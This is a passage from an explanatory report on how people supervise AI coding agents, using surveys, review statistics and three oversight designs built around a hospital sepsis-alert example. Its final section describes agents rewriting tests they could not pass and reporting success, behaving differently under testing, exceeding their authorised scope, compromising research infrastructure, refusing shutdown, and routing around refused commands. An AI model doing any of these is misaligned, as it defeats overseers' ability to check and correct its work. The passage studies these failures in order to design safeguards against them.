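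Agents like this are difficult for all three paradigms. The engineer described the task in ordinary language, and the agent may have misinterpreted it. It might have silenced every warning about a patient with a missing reading, including patients whose temperature nobody has had time to take. A technology-centred team would rely on tests, but a test with a loose sensor would pass despite this mistake. A human-centred team would want the engineer to follow what the agent does, but it edits files faster than she can read them. An interaction-centred team would plan how she and the agent should exchange information, but she may have several other agents running and little attention left for this one.

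### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced the problem of numbers first. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can control at once. Applied to agents, it is

agents per supervisor = time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each check takes + 1

Suppose an agent can work for 40 minutes before the engineer has to check it, and each check takes her 10 minutes. After checking one agent, she has time to check four others before returning to the first, so she can supervise five. If each check takes 20 minutes, she can supervise only three.

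The supervisor cannot necessarily handle more agents when each one works for longer. An agent that works for 80 minutes instead of 40 usually produces more for her to check. If checking takes 20 minutes instead of 10, she can still supervise only five agents.

The formula also assumes that the agents need her one after another. If the working and checking times instead varied randomly around 40 and 10 minutes, as in a standard queueing model, several agents would sometimes need her at once. With five agents, each would wait about 12 minutes on average for its check, although the engineer would have nothing to do for about a fifth of the time.

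She also needs time to remember what an agent was doing before she can judge its work. If that takes five minutes, each check takes 15 minutes and she can supervise three agents. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed the same kind of preparation and came in early to get a feel for the process, but they had only one plant to understand.

The most serious omission is whether the checks find errors. The engineer could supervise 21 agents if she cut each check to two minutes, but she might then catch so few errors that her reviews would be worthless or even harmful, as in the earlier reviewer calculation. How long an agent can safely work alone is also hard to judge. A lost robot usually ends up somewhere it obviously shouldn't be, but a coding agent that misunderstands its task in the first few minutes may still look productive three hours later.

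OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A single agent running day and night completes three such workdays in 24 hours, mostly while its supervisor is at home, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher was supervising three agents.

OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of those that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. Some might have succeeded without help, and OpenAI used software to classify the outcomes. But if agents often need help partway through a long task, at unpredictable times, a supervisor can't plan her day around a fixed 40 minutes.

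### When a company doubled its output

A supervisor who falls behind can let the work wait or check less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that mostly checked less. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code.

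| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests the company once had, 11 went without human review. It now had 310, of which about 99 went without it.

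The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. As He and colleagues point out, the measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers also can't reverse a mistake until someone notices it. If the sepsis alert failed to go off for patients with missing temperatures, the supplier might not find out for months.

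The study can't attribute the whole increase in output to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46 and that the rest of the increase came from changes across the company. They regard this company, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, as close to a best case.

Evidence from public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it depends largely on who submits the code. Among the heavy users that the paper calls fleet operators,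 the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that when people worked with AI, project members closed most of their pull requests without an explicit review.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

Supervising a coding agent involves checking its actions as well as reviewing the finished code. While it works, an agent may ask to run a command, open a file or connect to an outside service, and these actions can do damage that doesn't show in the code. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both kinds of check in August and September 2026.

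About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to examine the agents' requests less. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

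Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, and it relies on volunteers' own reports. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 responses, most because people had finished too quickly.

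One likely reason people approve requests carelessly is that they receive so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

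Even when there are few requests, people approve some that they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action approved 40.3% of the ones that went too far. If each decision were independent, an agent that attempted three such actions would get at least one approved about 79% of the time.

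Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

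Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve nothing in advance may also have to interrupt more because the agent goes wrong more often. The records don't show whether people interrupted the right turns. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so these habits may not carry over to an agent that works for hours.

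Users make most of their corrections after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted agents in only about 3.5% to 5.2% of cases but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. They therefore seem to focus mainly on whether the agent is doing the right job, but a dangerous command can cause damage even when the job is otherwise going well.

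### Three designs for one coding agent

The supplier could organise the work on the loose-sensor change in three ways. Suppose the agent takes 400 actions over its three hours, and the engineer tests the finished program at the end in every case.

Under *run to completion*, which is closest to technology-centred design, the engineer gives the instruction and sees nothing until the agent has finished. The agent has authority over every step, and she decides whether to accept the result. Tests can catch a crash, but they will miss a misreading of the instruction that nobody thought to test for. They also can't undo harm the agent did along the way, such as deleting records from a live database.

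*SWE-chat* found more new security weaknesses when users left all the coding to the agent. A security scanner detected 0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. After subtracting the weaknesses that the changes removed, the net increases were 0.39, 0.07 and 0.08 respectively. People may leave all the coding to agents mainly in projects where security matters little, so the figures don't prove that lack of supervision caused the difference.

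Under *approval at each step*, the simplest version of the human-centred rule, the agent can't act until the engineer agrees. This formally gives her full authority, but at 30 seconds per request, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes on approvals. That is longer than the agent's work would take, and she could not supervise a second agent meanwhile. At three seconds per request, she would finish in 20 minutes but would hardly be reading the requests. Even if she checked each one carefully, she could miss the mistake about missing temperatures, because each edit would look harmless on its own.

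Under *agreed scope*, the interaction-centred version, the engineer and the agent first agree on what the change covers. The agent may alter only the part of the program that handles sensors, and it may silence a warning only when a sensor reports that it is loose. It works on a copy that contains no patient data, so she can discard anything it does there. It stops after writing its plan and again when the first version runs, and it needs her permission for any action she could not undo.

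*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes people with power over a system's goals and constraints as *over the loop*. The engineer would be over the loop when she set the scope, then in the loop for the irreversible actions and on the loop for the rest.

Such actions may be rare enough for her to examine properly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, or about three in 400. If she spent 20 minutes on the scope, ten at each of the two stops and five on each irreversible action, she would need 55 minutes. But the estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, which classified each action without seeing what happened before or after it.

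| Design | Who holds authority during the work | Errors most likely to get through | Engineer's time before the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to completion | The agent | Wrong interpretations that no test covers, and damage done along the way | About 5 minutes |
| Approval at each step | The engineer | Harmful steps approved out of habit, and harmless-looking steps that add up to a mistake | 3 hours 20 minutes |
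| Agreed scope | The agent within the limits, the engineer over the limits and irreversible actions | A badly drawn scope, and serious actions that the rules treat as routine | About 55 minutes |

Developers seem to want something like an agreed scope for the agent's work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

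However, a preference is not evidence of safety, and the experiment on permissions gives reason for caution. Some participants wrote four rules in advance about what the agent could do and when it had to ask. In the first group of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). When the rules referred an excessive action to participants, they approved it about two-thirds of the time. They may have thought the rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

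The result is evidence against asking each user to invent her own rules in a few minutes. It is weaker evidence against having the supplier give every engineer rules that a security team has written and tested. The experiment also did not test confining the agent to a disposable copy, a protection that works even if the engineer approves everything.

The rules also have to cover both the command an agent uses and what the action achieves. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the engineer refuses a command that deletes old test results, for example, the agent might write a short program that deletes them. They also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. An agent with permission to edit the sensor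 code could make the alert miss infections without exceeding that permission.

### When the agent may not share the engineer's goal

So far the agent has misunderstood the engineer but has reported honestly and stopped where they had agreed it would. Designers can't take either for granted, because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026. An agent can pursue a different goal from its user's without being malicious. For example, an agent rewarded in training for passing tests might change a test it could not pass and report success.

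Each paradigm depends on some cooperation from the agent. Technology-centred designers assume that a machine behaves in use much as it did in testing, which may be false if an agent can recognise a test and acts differently during it. Human-centred designers assume that the person in charge can find out what the machine is doing, but much of what the engineer knows comes from the agent's own account, and she can't overrule a step that the account leaves out.

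Of the three groups, interaction-centred designers assume the most about the agent's willingness to cooperate. Coactive design requires that partners can observe, predict and direct each other, and the first of the IMPACTS properties is that the machine's goals match its users'. These requirements are sensible for a cooperative partner, but an agent with a different goal could appear to meet many of them by sending clear, polite and frequent messages, and the engineer might trust it more because it communicated well.

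In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a cooperating partner but reserve the final decision for people. They argue that the traditional view of AI as a tool fails as soon as a model disobeys, and cite a news article reporting that an OpenAI model refused to shut down in 2025. A news article is weak evidence of how the model behaved. The argument also works against their own position, because a person's final decision has no effect if the AI can ignore it.

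Limits on access work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. If the engineer never gives the agent the password to the live database, it can't use that password to delete patients' records, whether it misunderstood her or has some other aim. She can also keep backups where the agent can't alter them, and have a separate program record its actions so that she doesn't need to rely on the agent's own report. The lockout on a pain pump works similarly, but it limits the patient instead of the machine.

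Limits can also reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that confining Claude Code to a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer, cut permission requests by 84%. But it adds that a sandbox protects users only if somebody has configured it correctly. One forgotten connection to the hospital's network could make the sandbox useless, and the engineer would be less likely to notice because she was getting fewer requests.

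A more capable agent may also find gaps in its limits that the designers missed, so the limits have to improve as the agents do. Tightening them can disrupt work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI did much less of one type of training while its teams adapted their work. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to loosen such limits, much as Boeing was tempted to avoid simulator training.

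Access limits also can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job. The loose-sensor agent's task is to change when the alert stays silent, so no password or sandbox would stop it from silencing too many warnings. To catch that, the engineer or a colleague would have to read the few lines that decide which warnings to suppress, and test them on the case of a patient whose temperature nobody has taken.
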